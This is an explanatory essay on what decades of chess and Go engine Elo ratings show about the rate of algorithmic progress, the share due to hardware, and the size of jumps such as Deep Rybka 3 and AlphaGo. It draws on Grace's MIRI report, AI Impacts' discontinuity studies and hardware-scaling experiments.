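# Elo trends in chess and Go as evidence about algorithmic progress and sudden jumps in AI

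## What Elo ratings measure and why they were applied to AI progress

Chess and Go programs have had strength ratings for decades, and AI forecasters use those ratings as a record of how software improves. Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered much of that record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Grace studied how existing algorithms had improved because she expected the smartest minds to be software one day, and such minds might improve as quickly as their algorithms could. Besides chess and Go, the report covers logic problems, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimization problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Grace called it a collection of first glances. Its data end in 2013, and AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, later reposted the findings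 with a note that machine learning had progressed faster since then.

MIRI wanted the data for a debate about the "intelligence explosion". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design an even better machine, and that human intelligence would then fall far behind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI would further improve by putting its gains back into better hardware and algorithms. The evidence he considered included chess programs, the evolution of the human brain and the growth of computing power. He thought that plotting chess strength against calendar time was too shallow, because strength would rise sooner if the engineers worked faster. He wanted a model of strength as a function of computing resources and the total time engineers had spent on the algorithms.

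The debate over chess and Go comes down to three questions: how fast the software improves, how much of the gain comes from faster hardware, and whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. Grace tied the answers fairly directly to forecasts. If algorithms reliably became twice as good in somewhere between six months and five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. Big jumps would make the transition more abrupt and could let a small group get ahead and stay there. The hardware share matters because an AI could rewrite its own code much sooner than anyone could build a new chip factory. Grace did not expect past rates to carry over unchanged, because AIs doing research may be more productive than human researchers and mature AI would probably attract much more investment.

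Compute is the amount of calculation a program may use, counted in operations, positions searched or time on a given machine. In its announcement of Grace's report, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, MIRI defined algorithmic progress as better performance from a fixed amount of hardware. For machine learning, OpenAI instead holds performance fixed and measures how much less compute developers need to train a system that reaches it. A discontinuity is a jump above the past trend, measured by the number of extra years of earlier progress it represents. If the best program gains 50 points a year and a new one appears 200 points above the trend, the discontinuity is four years. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI passes from roughly human ability to far greater ability and influence.

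### The Elo formula

The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised his system for the US Chess Federation, and FIDE, the international federation, adopted it in 1970. It predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the expected score is the average over many games. Equally rated players each expect 0.5. With a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger player expects 1/1.56, or 0.64. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 1/1.1, or 0.91. Each additional 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

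The choice of 400 is partly historical. According to the University at Buffalo's course notes, *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the US federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players, and Elo wanted a one-class gap to mean a score of about 75 percent for the stronger player. A score of exactly 75 percent corresponds to a gap of 191 points.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant. Under FIDE's rules (2023), K is 10 for players who have reached 2400, so such a player gains 5 points for beating an equally rated opponent. Groups of enthusiasts rate engines by running large numbers of test games, and they publish lists of the fitted ratings. The main lists here are from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT).

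### Where the scale gives out

The formula uses only the rating difference D, so adding 500 points to everyone on a list changes no predictions. A rating has meaning only relative to a chosen reference player. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, warn against comparing ratings from groups with different reference players. The measured gap also depends on the time limits, opponents and opening positions. So an engine rated 3400 on a computer list can't usefully be described as 600 points stronger than a grandmaster rated 2800 on FIDE's list.

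Large rating gaps are hard to measure even within one pool. In FIDE's table, one extra percentage point of score corresponds to 7 rating points near an even score, but 88 between 98 and 99 percent. A perfect score sets no upper limit on the gap, so FIDE calls it "necessarily indeterminate" and enters 800 by convention. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 playing an opponent rated 1900. The table rounds the grandmaster's expected score to 100 percent, so a win doesn't change the grandmaster's rating. The problem is worse between people and engines, because measuring the gap would require a human to play Stockfish long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

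A rating list gets round this with a chain. A plays B, B plays C, and the formula supplies the gap between A and C. The trouble is that the answer then depends on the assumed curve. François Labelle (2021), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, gives a neat example: if A beats B 80 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time, the formula above makes A a 94.1 percent favorite over C, while the bell curve that Elo first proposed makes it 95.4. (FIDE still uses the bell curve, which is why its table shows 0.92 and not 0.91 for a gap of 400.)

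Real games fit neither curve perfectly. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Arthur Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 engine games. Against much stronger opponents, humans scored somewhat better than the formula predicts, and engines scored worse. So the sum of many small rating gaps may not accurately predict how the weakest and strongest players would score against each other.

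Draws also compress the rating gaps between top engines. Stockfish's developers describe a 100-game match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner was convincingly better but scored only 58.5 percent, which converts to about 60 Elo points. The gap would be about 390 points if only the 21 decisive games counted. Among engines rated above 2900, Berg found that equal opponents drew between 46 and 84 percent of their games, with more draws at higher ratings. Testers can reduce draws and widen the gaps by starting games from positions that already favor one side. If the curve flattens at the top of an engine list, the cause may therefore be partly the frequency of draws in high-level chess and the choice of openings, so the flattening alone doesn't show that programmers have run out of ideas.

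### How the programs choose a move

A chess engine searches ahead by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. At the end of each line, an evaluation function assigns the position a number, high if White seems better off and low if Black does. The engine then works backwards to find its best move, assuming that White always picks the highest number available and Black the lowest. It searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out, and plays the best move it has found.

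The number of possible positions grows exponentially with search depth. White has 20 possible first moves, and a middlegame position usually offers more. Programmers limit the search with pruning, which drops unpromising branches, and reductions, which search doubtful branches less deeply. They also use extensions to search important moves, such as checks, more deeply. According to Stockfish's developers, version 15.1 considers on average only about 1.5 moves per half-move at high depth. At that rate, a search 50 half-moves deep examines about 640 million positions. An engine that examined 30 moves at every turn would reach roughly as many after six half-moves. Because its search is so selective, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a cruder, exhaustive search would find.

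For most of the history of computer chess, experts wrote the evaluation function by hand using chess concepts. Stockfish now uses a neural network. Its developers deleted the handwritten version in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo points weaker, according to the project's page *Syzygy tablebases*. Both kinds of evaluation feed the same kind of search. An engine can therefore get stronger because faster hardware lets it examine more positions, or because better software chooses branches more cleverly or judges positions more accurately, and its Elo rating doesn't separate these causes.

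In the period Grace covers, Go programs mostly chose each move by simulating many games, called playouts, from the current position and favoring the moves that did well in them. Grace treats the number of playouts per move as a very good stand-in for compute.

Go has its own scale of strength. Amateur ranks rise through the kyu grades and then the dan grades, and a difference of one rank is roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player starts with to make the game even. Handicap stones measure the head start a player needs, while an Elo gap measures the expected score without one. In the conversions Labelle collected, the number of Elo points per stone varies from about 50 on one server to well over 200 among strong players. On another server, KGS, a stone corresponds to 148 points for players from 30 to 5 kyu and 226 for those at 2 dan and above. A program that gained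 one stone every year would therefore progress steadily in stones, but its yearly Elo gain on the KGS figures would grow by about half as it climbed.

### Choosing a measure and a task

Grace warned that the same trouble arises within chess, where progress can be slowing by one measure while speeding up by another. If a chess program's speed is doubled repeatedly, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially with the number of doublings, but its Elo rating grows roughly linearly. Its search depth also increases only in small steps, because each further level requires a multiple of the computation needed for the one before. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) reports that linear gains required exponential increases in computing power in chess, Go and three practical fields, including weather prediction.

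Elo ratings alone cannot settle whether progress is linear or exponential, because a rating can be rescaled. In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a university center for technology policy, Ed Felten pointed out that exponentiating a measure turns a straight line into an exponential, and taking logarithms turns it back. For Elo, the exponentiated number corresponds to a program's odds against a fixed opponent. If the program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line while those odds grow exponentially, by a third every year. Felten preferred plain Elo as the natural measure of chess skill, partly because chess officials had adopted it long before people were arguing about AI.

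Grace suggested instead that, to predict whether self-improvement would accelerate, one should probably measure the output in the same units as the input. This makes sense for a feedback loop, where the output of one round is the input of the next, but it is awkward for chess because an engine's skill at chess does not help anybody write a better engine.

Inputs are hard to measure. Even when one person writes a chess program, outsiders rarely know how many hours it took or how many of the ideas came from other people. Grace therefore collected mostly data on outputs and made rough assumptions about inputs. Hardware improves at a roughly known rate, so she estimated software's contribution by subtracting hardware's approximate contribution from overall progress. Human effort probably stays about the same over a few years, so a sudden jump in progress in that time likely has some other cause.

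Grace also worried about selection bias. The algorithms people write about may be the ones that improved unusually fast, and some authors pick examples to show off progress. In Boolean satisfiability, where a program must determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions, but surveys that used problems chosen after the fact showed markedly faster progress. Grace therefore trusted competitions more than retrospective studies, and trusted problems that researchers had chosen early more than those they chose once the gains were known.

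Chess does well by that standard, since researchers took it up as a test for machines in the 1950s, long before they knew how quickly programs would improve. But winning games is a single, easily measured goal that developers aim at directly, and Grace thought progress on such goals would tend to exceed progress on the vaguer qualities people care about. In speech recognition, for example, she noted that accuracy under set conditions is much easier to measure, and perhaps to improve, than the range of conditions in which a system works well. She still thought an optimistic sample was useful for showing the high end of progress, provided that people read it that way.

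## What the rating records show about speed and jumps

In chess, the best program gained around 50 Elo points a year for about four decades. Grace estimated this rate from several records. The most reliable is SSDF's list of the top program at the end of each year, which shows ratings rising fairly smoothly by 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. For earlier years, she used a graph by L. Stephen Coles, who calculated in 1994 that the best ratings had grown by about 40 points a year since 1960. She also used estimates for famous machines that Luke Muehlhauser had compiled from a book, a museum report and Wikipedia. At 50 points a year, each year's best program should score about 57 percent against the previous year's best and about 95 percent against the best from ten years earlier.

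The early estimates are unreliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which puts a program at about 800 in 1957 and gives no source. Coles's graph shows a machine above 1000 around 1950, but Alan Turing did not publish the first program able to play a full game until 1951, and it existed only on paper. If Moravec's 800 is right, the climb to 2902 for SSDF's top program in 2006 averages 43 points a year. The long-run rate therefore stays between 40 and 50 points a year even when the early estimate comes from a different source. It is much harder to tell from such data whether progress in the early decades was smooth from year to year.

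Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, but the evidence gets worse quickly for earlier years. Grace's oldest match results come from the Ing Cup, a computer Go tournament that ran until 2000. The winning program then played trainee professionals in their early teens, who gave it a large handicap, and the prize was larger for smaller handicaps. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell by a little under one stone a year on average. It fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and then did not change for another three years. Some of this unevenness came from the rules, which set handicaps in steps of two stones. Grace found no readily available data on the programs' hardware or thinking time.

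The records improve once programs start playing people regularly on the KGS server, because the ratings then rest on many games against humans. Zen19, a version of the leading program Zen, rose by close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013. The Go wiki Sensei's Library lists when various programs first held a rank for 20 rated games in a row, and those dates imply about the same rate. But the programs' owners could use any machine they liked, and tended to use more impressive ones in more important tournaments.

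The figures for the 1980s are mostly educated guesses. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that the data from before KGS are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The rate of one stone a year is therefore measured only from the mid-2000s on. For earlier years, it rests on a handful of handicap matches and on what people in the field remembered.

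### The 2008 jump in chess

The most noticeable jump in the chess record came at the end of 2008 and accounts for all the progress on SSDF's list between 2007 and 2012. Deep Rybka 3, a new version of the leading engine, took first place from Rybka 2.3.1. At the same time, SSDF began running some programs on a new computer with twice the processor speed of the old one, four cores instead of one, and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. The average program on the list gained 120 points.

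Each rating on SSDF's list belongs to a program running on a particular computer. When a new program on a new computer replaces an old program on an old one, the difference in rating is the sum of both changes. Someone with only this list could therefore attribute the whole jump to either the software or the machine. Playing more games only measures the sum more precisely. To separate the two effects, testers have to run the same program on both machines or find a list on which the machine stayed the same.

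CCRL and CEGT kept their hardware the same, and both show a huge jump around the time Deep Rybka 3 appeared. SSDF's jump was roughly 120 points bigger, which is what the new computer seems to have added for the average program. Grace concluded that the new engine and the new hardware each produced a large jump. On CCRL's list, which she followed from 2006, an earlier version of Rybka caused another large jump that year, while twelve other changes of leader barely show. Most of the visible unevenness in those years therefore came from one family of engines.

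Lists can also jump for reasons unrelated to how well the programs play. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on CEGT's list dropped by around 200 points at once, which suggests that the testers had changed their methods. Graham Banks of CCRL gave a similar explanation for the late jumps on that list. Apart from 2008, SSDF's top rating fell about as often as it rose, which makes little sense as a record of the best available program, since the older programs still existed. A jump of 100 or 200 points on only one list is therefore weak evidence, but the 2008 jump is convincing because it appears on all three.

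Grace saw no clear progress between Deep Rybka 3 and the end of her data in 2013. This counted against a popular claim that open-source engines had set off a burst of improvement by letting programmers share ideas. Robert Houdart said his engine Houdini, which then led the ratings, owed much of its strength to two open-source engines, Stockfish and IPPOLIT, but the lists showed no recent general speedup.

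### AI Impacts' test for discontinuities

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts measures the size of a jump. AI Impacts first decides whether the past trend looks linear or exponential, and when it began. It then takes the average rate between the trend's first and last points, without fitting a line to the points in between. The size of the jump is the number of years of progress the new record represents at that rate, minus the years that actually passed.

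In AI Impacts' example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development raises it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of at least ten years "substantial" and those of at least a hundred "large". Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, a burst of progress that only makes up for a long standstill doesn't count as a discontinuity.

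AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applied this to SSDF's year-end leaders from 1984 to 2018, assuming a linear trend in Elo. It found no discontinuity of ten years or more. The largest it noted was four years, in 2008, which AI Impacts attributed partly to SSDF's new hardware. The result is not independent of Grace's, because both used Wikipedia's copy of SSDF's ratings, which AI Impacts had not verified, and the explanation of the 2008 jump comes from her report.

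The estimated size of a jump also depends on how one judges the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates what appears to be the same jump to 2007 and puts its size at "a bit over five years". The disagreement is small, and both figures are well below ten years.

But a ten-year discontinuity is a large jump in chess. At 50 Elo points a year, a program would have to arrive 500 points above trend, or 550 points above a record set one year earlier. It would score about 95 percent against a program on trend. A program 400 points above trend would score 91 percent against one on trend, yet it would count as only an eight-year discontinuity. So the finding rules out sudden jumps of a decade's progress, but not smaller ones that would immediately make every rival engine obsolete.

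The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of the 2008 jump came from software. At the trend rate of 50 points a year, a four-year discontinuity over one year is a gain of about 250 points. Subtracting the 120 points due to SSDF's new computer leaves 130, which is a discontinuity of a little over a year and a half. Subtracting all 120 points probably removes too much, because better hardware had also contributed to the 50-point trend.

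A threshold set in years is easier to reach in slow fields than in fast ones. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), partly because earlier progress had been so slow. Chess engines were improving quickly, so each year of discontinuity requires a large gain in strength. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of them, while chess was among the 18 with none. Because it deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps, it treats such figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

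### Chess after Grace's data ended

The standstill that Grace saw after 2008 did not last. AI Impacts reports that SSDF's top rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3529 in 2019 and 3558 in July 2020. That is 656 points in about 14 years, or 47 a year, close to the earlier rate. The average covers a large jump, a change of hardware and several flat years, so a steady long-run rate does not guarantee steady progress from year to year.

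In August 2020 Stockfish adopted a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") to evaluate positions. After each move the engine recalculates only the parts of the network's first layer that the move affects, so an ordinary processor can run the network at every step of a fast search. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tracked how much less computation Stockfish needed for the same level of play between 2013 and 2024. Their curve drifts upward with small fluctuations, then jumps in 2020, which they attribute to the neural network. A standard model of random fluctuations around a steady drift does not produce such jumps, so they turned to models with a separate jump component.

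This is cleaner evidence of a software jump than SSDF's list gives for 2008, because it measures the computation needed and doesn't depend on which machines the testers owned. In Elo terms, the jump was still well short of ten years of progress at the old rate. The 250-point gap between the network and the handwritten evaluation in 2023 included three years of further work on the networks, so the first step was presumably smaller. Even a jump of the full 250 points would have equaled five years of progress at that rate.

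Chess may not have room for many more gains of that size. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that no player will ever go far above 4000, because chess is probably a draw and a strong enough engine can always hold it. The case for some ceiling is good, since even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistakes. But the figure of 4000 is closer to a guess, because Friedel offers no calculation for it, and a reader who extrapolated from the growing share of draws in engine games put the limit at 3700 to 3800. If ratings rose 50 points a year from 3558 in 2020, they would reach 4000 around 2029.

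### The size of AlphaGo's jump

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none. It combined the playouts of earlier programs with neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) gives ratings for AlphaGo and its predecessors on one Elo scale. Crazy Stone, the best earlier program, had 1929 points and Zen had 1888. AlphaGo had 2890 on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, and 3140 when distributed over many machines with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

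AI Impacts has not published a finished study of this jump, and its index of work on the continuity of progress lists chess but not Go. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts called recent Go AI a "particularly important" case to check, using Elo ratings adjusted for hardware. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) is the closest thing to a result. It estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level (before 1987) to superhuman play (2017), but it does not measure how far AlphaGo departed from the trend.

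AI Impacts' method gives a rough estimate of AlphaGo's jump from DeepMind's ratings. In its paper, DeepMind equates one amateur dan rank on KGS with about 230 Elo points, and the earlier trend was about one stone, or one rank, a year. On a single machine, AlphaGo was 961 points above Crazy Stone, or 4.2 years of progress at that rate. The distributed version was 1,211 points above, or 5.3 years. The rival programs were recent versions, so subtracting the elapsed time, probably a year or less, leaves a discontinuity of roughly three to five years.

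Other baselines give larger numbers. Go programs spent most of the three decades at kyu level, where a stone is worth only about 148 points on KGS, so a straight line fitted to Elo over the whole period could rise by much less than 230 points a year. Progress in the top ranks on KGS had also slowed in the last few years before AlphaGo, which would justify a baseline of perhaps half a stone a year.

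| Earlier trend | AlphaGo on a single machine | Distributed AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| One stone a year at 230 Elo points per stone | 4.2 years | 5.3 years |
| One stone a year at 148 Elo points per stone | 6.5 years | 8.2 years |
| Half a stone a year at 230 Elo points per stone | 8.4 years | 10.5 years |

These figures are before subtracting the elapsed time. Only the distributed version reaches ten years, and only against the slowest trend. Subtracting half a year or more would put that figure at or below the ten-year threshold.

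The programs also ran on unequal hardware. Crazy Stone used 32 processors and Zen used 8, both without graphics chips, so even the single-machine comparison favors AlphaGo. The trend before AlphaGo has the same problem. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which plots publicized games between leading programs and humans, notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two cores. The jump due to software alone was therefore smaller than the table suggests, but these ratings cannot show by how much.

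A gap of 961 points is also hard to measure directly, because it implies that AlphaGo would win 99.6 percent of its games against Crazy Stone. In some games, DeepMind gave the other programs a head start of four handicap stones. AlphaGo on a single machine still won 77 percent of those games against Crazy Stone and 86 percent against Zen. A score of 77 percent corresponds to 210 points, or nearly one more stone, so the gap to Crazy Stone was about five stones. At one stone a year, that is about five years of progress, close to the estimate from the ratings.

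Expectations about computer Go varied before AlphaGo. DeepMind's paper described the program's victory over a professional as a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away. In 2011, however, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the rating trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in about four years, which was off by only about a year. Someone who extrapolated from the slower years just before AlphaGo would have been much more surprised.

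AlphaGo then kept improving faster than any earlier Go program had. DeepMind's next paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), rates the version that played Fan Hui at 3144 and the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 at 3739. It puts AlphaGo Master, from early 2017, at 4858 and AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, at 5185. AlphaGo Zero is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone, a gain that would take 14 years at 230 points a year but took about two. Measured as one step, this is a discontinuity of about 12 years. But AI Impacts compares each new record with the one before, and by that method the largest step is still the first, at around five years. If DeepMind had kept its work secret until October 2017, the same research would have passed the ten-year test.

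The later ratings should be treated with some caution, because few opponents outside the AlphaGo family could give these programs a serious game. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, which corresponds to a gap of about 363 points, close to the 327 in the published ratings. That match directly checks only one step, and it doesn't show what a gap of 3,000 points would mean between programs as different as AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone. If a stone is worth more than 230 points at this level, as it tends to be among stronger players, the 14-year figure would also be smaller when measured in stones.

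## Experiments that separate software from hardware

To subtract hardware's contribution from the overall gain in Elo, Grace needed to know how many points a faster machine adds. CCRL's ratings of Rybka suggested that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points, and according to forum folklore, doubling processor speed adds 60. If speed doubles every two years, 60 points per doubling comes to 30 a year, a little over half of the 50 points a year that the best programs gained. Grace concludes that the evidence is consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain in chess, but warns that the estimates are very noisy. She gives about the same share for Go.

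Her abstract puts the gains from algorithms, across the fields she studied, at 50 to 100 percent of the gains from hardware. This implies that software supplied between a third of total progress, if it added half as much as hardware, and a half, if it added just as much. Her figure for chess and Go is at the top of that range.

SSDF's change of computer in 2008 shows how uncertain estimates of hardware's contribution are. The new computer added 120 points to the average program. Grace credited about 30 of these to the 64-bit operating system and most of the rest to the extra cores, which left between 0 and 30 for the doubled processor speed. She thought this was close to the folklore, although the folklore figure for doubling processor speed was 60. If a doubling could add anywhere from 0 to 60 points, subtraction can't measure hardware's share very precisely.

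Controlled experiments go back to the 1970s, when Ken Thompson matched copies of his chess program BELLE that differed only in how many half-moves ahead they searched. Each extra half-move was worth about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. David Levy and Monroe Newborn, who reported the experiment, estimated that searching one half-move deeper takes about six times the speed, so 200 points per half-move is roughly 77 per doubling of speed. They also observed that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained 200 points for each half-move that better hardware added. As Grace points out, this would mean software made almost no progress in eleven years, which seems implausible. BELLE's results also imply that each half-move should have been worth less than 200 points by then, since the best programs were mostly rated above 2000.

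Comparisons on equal hardware show that software improved. On CCRL's list, Rybka 4.1 was a little over 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006. Komodo, the top engine in 2013 with the same number of processors, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1. That is about 37 points a year from software alone. Nearly all of the gain came in the 2008 jump, so Grace did not treat this as a long-run rate.

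### Why computing power seems to explain almost everything

In a later study, hardware appears to account for far more than half of the improvement. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a line to them. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling, and computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in ratings. For Go programs since 1990, a tenfold increase was associated with 246 more points, but computing power explained only 49 percent of the variation. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on a similar figure for chess of 200 points.

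*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that if Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as a power of its compute. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, each such increase multiplies those odds by about four.

The 88 percent does not contradict Grace's figure of half, because it measures how closely ratings follow compute. Software improved over the same decades, so programs with more compute usually had better software too, and the fitted line includes the effect of both. A line fitted to calendar year instead of compute might fit about as well. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this by counting "the algorithm changes needed to harness it" along with computing power. For chess they also measure computing power in positions searched per second, so making the code run faster on the same machine raises the program's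 measured computing power.

The study's appendix applies a stricter test, checking whether changes in computing power go with changes in rating. The chess estimate falls from 242 points to 93, and computing power explains just 3 percent of the variation. The Go result is stronger, at 209 points and 24 percent. This test can miss real effects, because programmers may need years to exploit a new machine. The study's evidence of cause and effect comes mainly from engineers' experiments and from the sums that developers willingly paid for bigger computers. It concedes that this argument may not hold for chess after 1997, when spending on hardware fell. The study therefore can't separate the contribution of compute from that of the software that improved alongside it.

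### What a doubling is worth

The gain from doubling compute also depends on how much an engine already has. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Kai Laskos played the engine Houdini 3 against itself, allowing one side twice as many positions per move. He repeated this for 13 successive doublings, with about 5,000 games at each of the lowest levels and 1,000 at the highest. The last column below shows the gain recalculated from his results without the draws.

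| Positions per move | Elo gain | Draws | Elo gain from decisive games only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 16% | 416 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 33% | 305 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 51% | 273 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 61% | 223 |
| 8 million to 16 million | 68 | 67% | 234 |

In ordinary Elo, doubling compute adds more than four times as much at the bottom of the tested range as at the top. Much of this decline comes from draws, as Adam Hair argued in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. When only decisive games are counted, the gain falls by a little under half and roughly levels off by the top of the range. Laskos extrapolated the ordinary Elo curve to unlimited compute and put a perfect engine at about 4810 on CCRL's scale, well above Friedel's ceiling of 4000. Another forum member, Uri Blass, suspected that adding up so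 many tiny rating gaps inflates the total.

The gain from each doubling varies by engine. Stockfish 8 gained only 14 points from its last doubling, to 17 million positions per move, while Houdini 3 gained 68 at a similar level. The Stockfish figure comes from just 100 games, so its margin of error is around 40 points either way, but the few doublings before it also gained far less than Houdini's. Subtracting a fixed 60 points per doubling would therefore understate hardware's contribution in the early decades and possibly overstate it in recent ones.

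Measuring software progress in units of compute avoids having to decide what an Elo point means. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute an old program needs to match a newer one. In a 2008 test that Grace cites, the strong Go program MoGo with 64 playouts per move played about as well as the much weaker FatMan with 1,024. MoGo's better software therefore had the same effect as 16 times as many playouts.

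### Christiano's design

The compute-equivalent gain depends on the level of play at which testers measure it. Programmers design a new engine for the machines of its day, and some of its ideas may help only when the engine can search a great many positions. Such gains are adaptation to hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an experiment to separate them from the gains due to better software and bigger computers, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version.

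He wanted testers to take two engines from very different years, each close to the best of its time, and equalize their strength in two ways. On the old engine's hardware, they would cut the new engine's compute until the two were equal. On the new engine's hardware, they would raise the old engine's compute until it caught up. The first test measures how much better the software has become at the old task, and the second measures that improvement plus the software's adaptation to newer hardware.

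Suppose the new engine needs only 1 percent of the old hardware to match the old engine, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one. Better software then accounts for a factor of 100, and adaptation to hardware accounts for the remaining factor of 100. Christiano noted that the match on old hardware may understate software progress, because programmers have mostly stopped trying to make engines play well on tiny machines.

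The proposal includes several controls. Both engines should have the same amount of memory as the old machine when they play at the old level. Testers should remove opening books, endgame databases and anything learned with more compute than the old programmers could have afforded, or at least measure their effect. They should also check the results against a third engine, in case one engine happens to exploit the other's weaknesses.

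### New engines on old machines

Hippke (2020) had already done part of the experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang*, which estimated how well Stockfish 8, released in 2016, would have played on the computers of the 1990s. A hardware overhang exists when existing machines could perform much better if better algorithms were known. Hippke, who posts on the forum LessWrong, ran about 10,000 games in which he reduced the number of positions Stockfish could search, then matched each search speed to the processors of a given year.

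Slowed to the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 played at about 2850, Kasparov's rating. Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated the hardware overhang at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used measurements of Stockfish's speed on real PCs in place of general processor ratings. This moved the date at which Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on a PC of the time from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC engines reached that level only around 2006, so the gap was still about ten years. The new date is also uncertain. The paper lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 as running Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second. At the paper's baseline of 22.5 seconds per move, that is about 140,000 positions, enough for a rating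 of nearly 3000 in its own table, which is above Kasparov's. According to the paper, its matching of speeds to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few.

His simulated machines also differed from real ones. He kept memory constant, although early PCs had much less, and running Stockfish on the oldest processors required a special build. But programmers who adapted Stockfish to a 486 might make it several times faster. Kasparov's rating comes from human tournaments and Stockfish's baseline from CCRL, so "Kasparov's level" is only approximate. Even so, a home computer of the mid-to-late 1990s could probably have played at about world-champion strength with software from 2016.

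The overhang was smaller for neural networks. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large network, reached about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only half the compute for the same rating. Some networks would not run on old machines, because they would not fit in memory.

### Old engines on new machines

For the other half of the experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first ran Rebel 6, a strong commercial program from the 1990s, against Stockfish on a modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was much weaker but not by how much. Hippke estimated that collecting even ten draws could take 15 days of computing on one processor core.

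He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good processor costing less than $1,000 rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points.

Stockfish's developers had found a similar result. In a test quoted in the forum thread *SMP SF Formula*, running the engine on eight processor threads instead of one added 179 ± 14 Elo points. Eight threads are slightly less effective than a processor eight times as fast, so the two figures agree fairly well.

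Hippke divided the 189 points by the rating gap between the two versions. The gap was 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, so he concluded that compute explains 30 to 50 percent of progress and algorithms explain the rest.

If both versions of Stockfish used the same number of processors, the 379 points already exclude hardware gains, and the 189 points from hardware come on top of them. CCRL requires its testers to benchmark their machines and adjust the thinking time to match a reference computer, so that engines search comparable numbers of positions on any machine. In the thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Graham Banks of CCRL gives the example of a fast machine that plays 40 moves in 15 minutes, while an older one gets 32 minutes.

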